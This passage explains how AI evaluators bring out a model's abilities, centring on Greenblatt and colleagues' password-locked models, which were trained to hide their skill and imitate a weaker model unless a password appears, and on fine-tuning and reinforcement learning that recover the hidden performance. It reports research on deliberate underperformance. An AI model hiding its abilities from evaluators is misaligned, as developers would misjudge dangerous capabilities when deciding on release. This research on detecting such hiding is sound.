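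How much help to give the model depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a chatbot for customers wants to know how well it answers their questions as they word them. *Position* (2025) criticises AI evaluations for treating scores as measures of capability without saying what "capability" means, which leaves it unclear what a higher score shows.

### Testing elicitation with hidden abilities

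A poor prompt matters more when the ability being tested is dangerous. AI developers test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and use the results to decide whether to release it. If an evaluator's prompt fails to bring out such an ability, the developer may release a model that someone with a better prompt can misuse.

Evaluators usually cannot check how much of a model's ability they missed, because they don't know everything it can do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned models with about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, mainly through further fine-tuning, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

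On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred examples.

The MMLU result makes it harder to interpret the experiment in which Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o to count r's. Training a model to give short answers can take many examples even when it already has the ability, so the thousands of examples they used don't necessarily show that GPT-4o learned something new.

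The quality of the examples also mattered. Locked models trained on a weaker model's solutions did better than that model but often remained far below their hidden level. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no worked solutions, recovered most of the hidden ability at programming. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

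Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to bring out than abilities hidden behind a password, because a model's failure to use them may depend on its context in more complicated ways. In a small experiment with simple functions, unlocking models that had learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned it afterwards.

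*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar criticism of password-locked models: they are so easy to unlock that success with them is weak evidence that a method would work on more capable models. It therefore introduces models that keep withholding answers under stronger prompting and training. Evaluators who use such models also have to check that the ability survived the training that hid it, since otherwise no method could bring it out.
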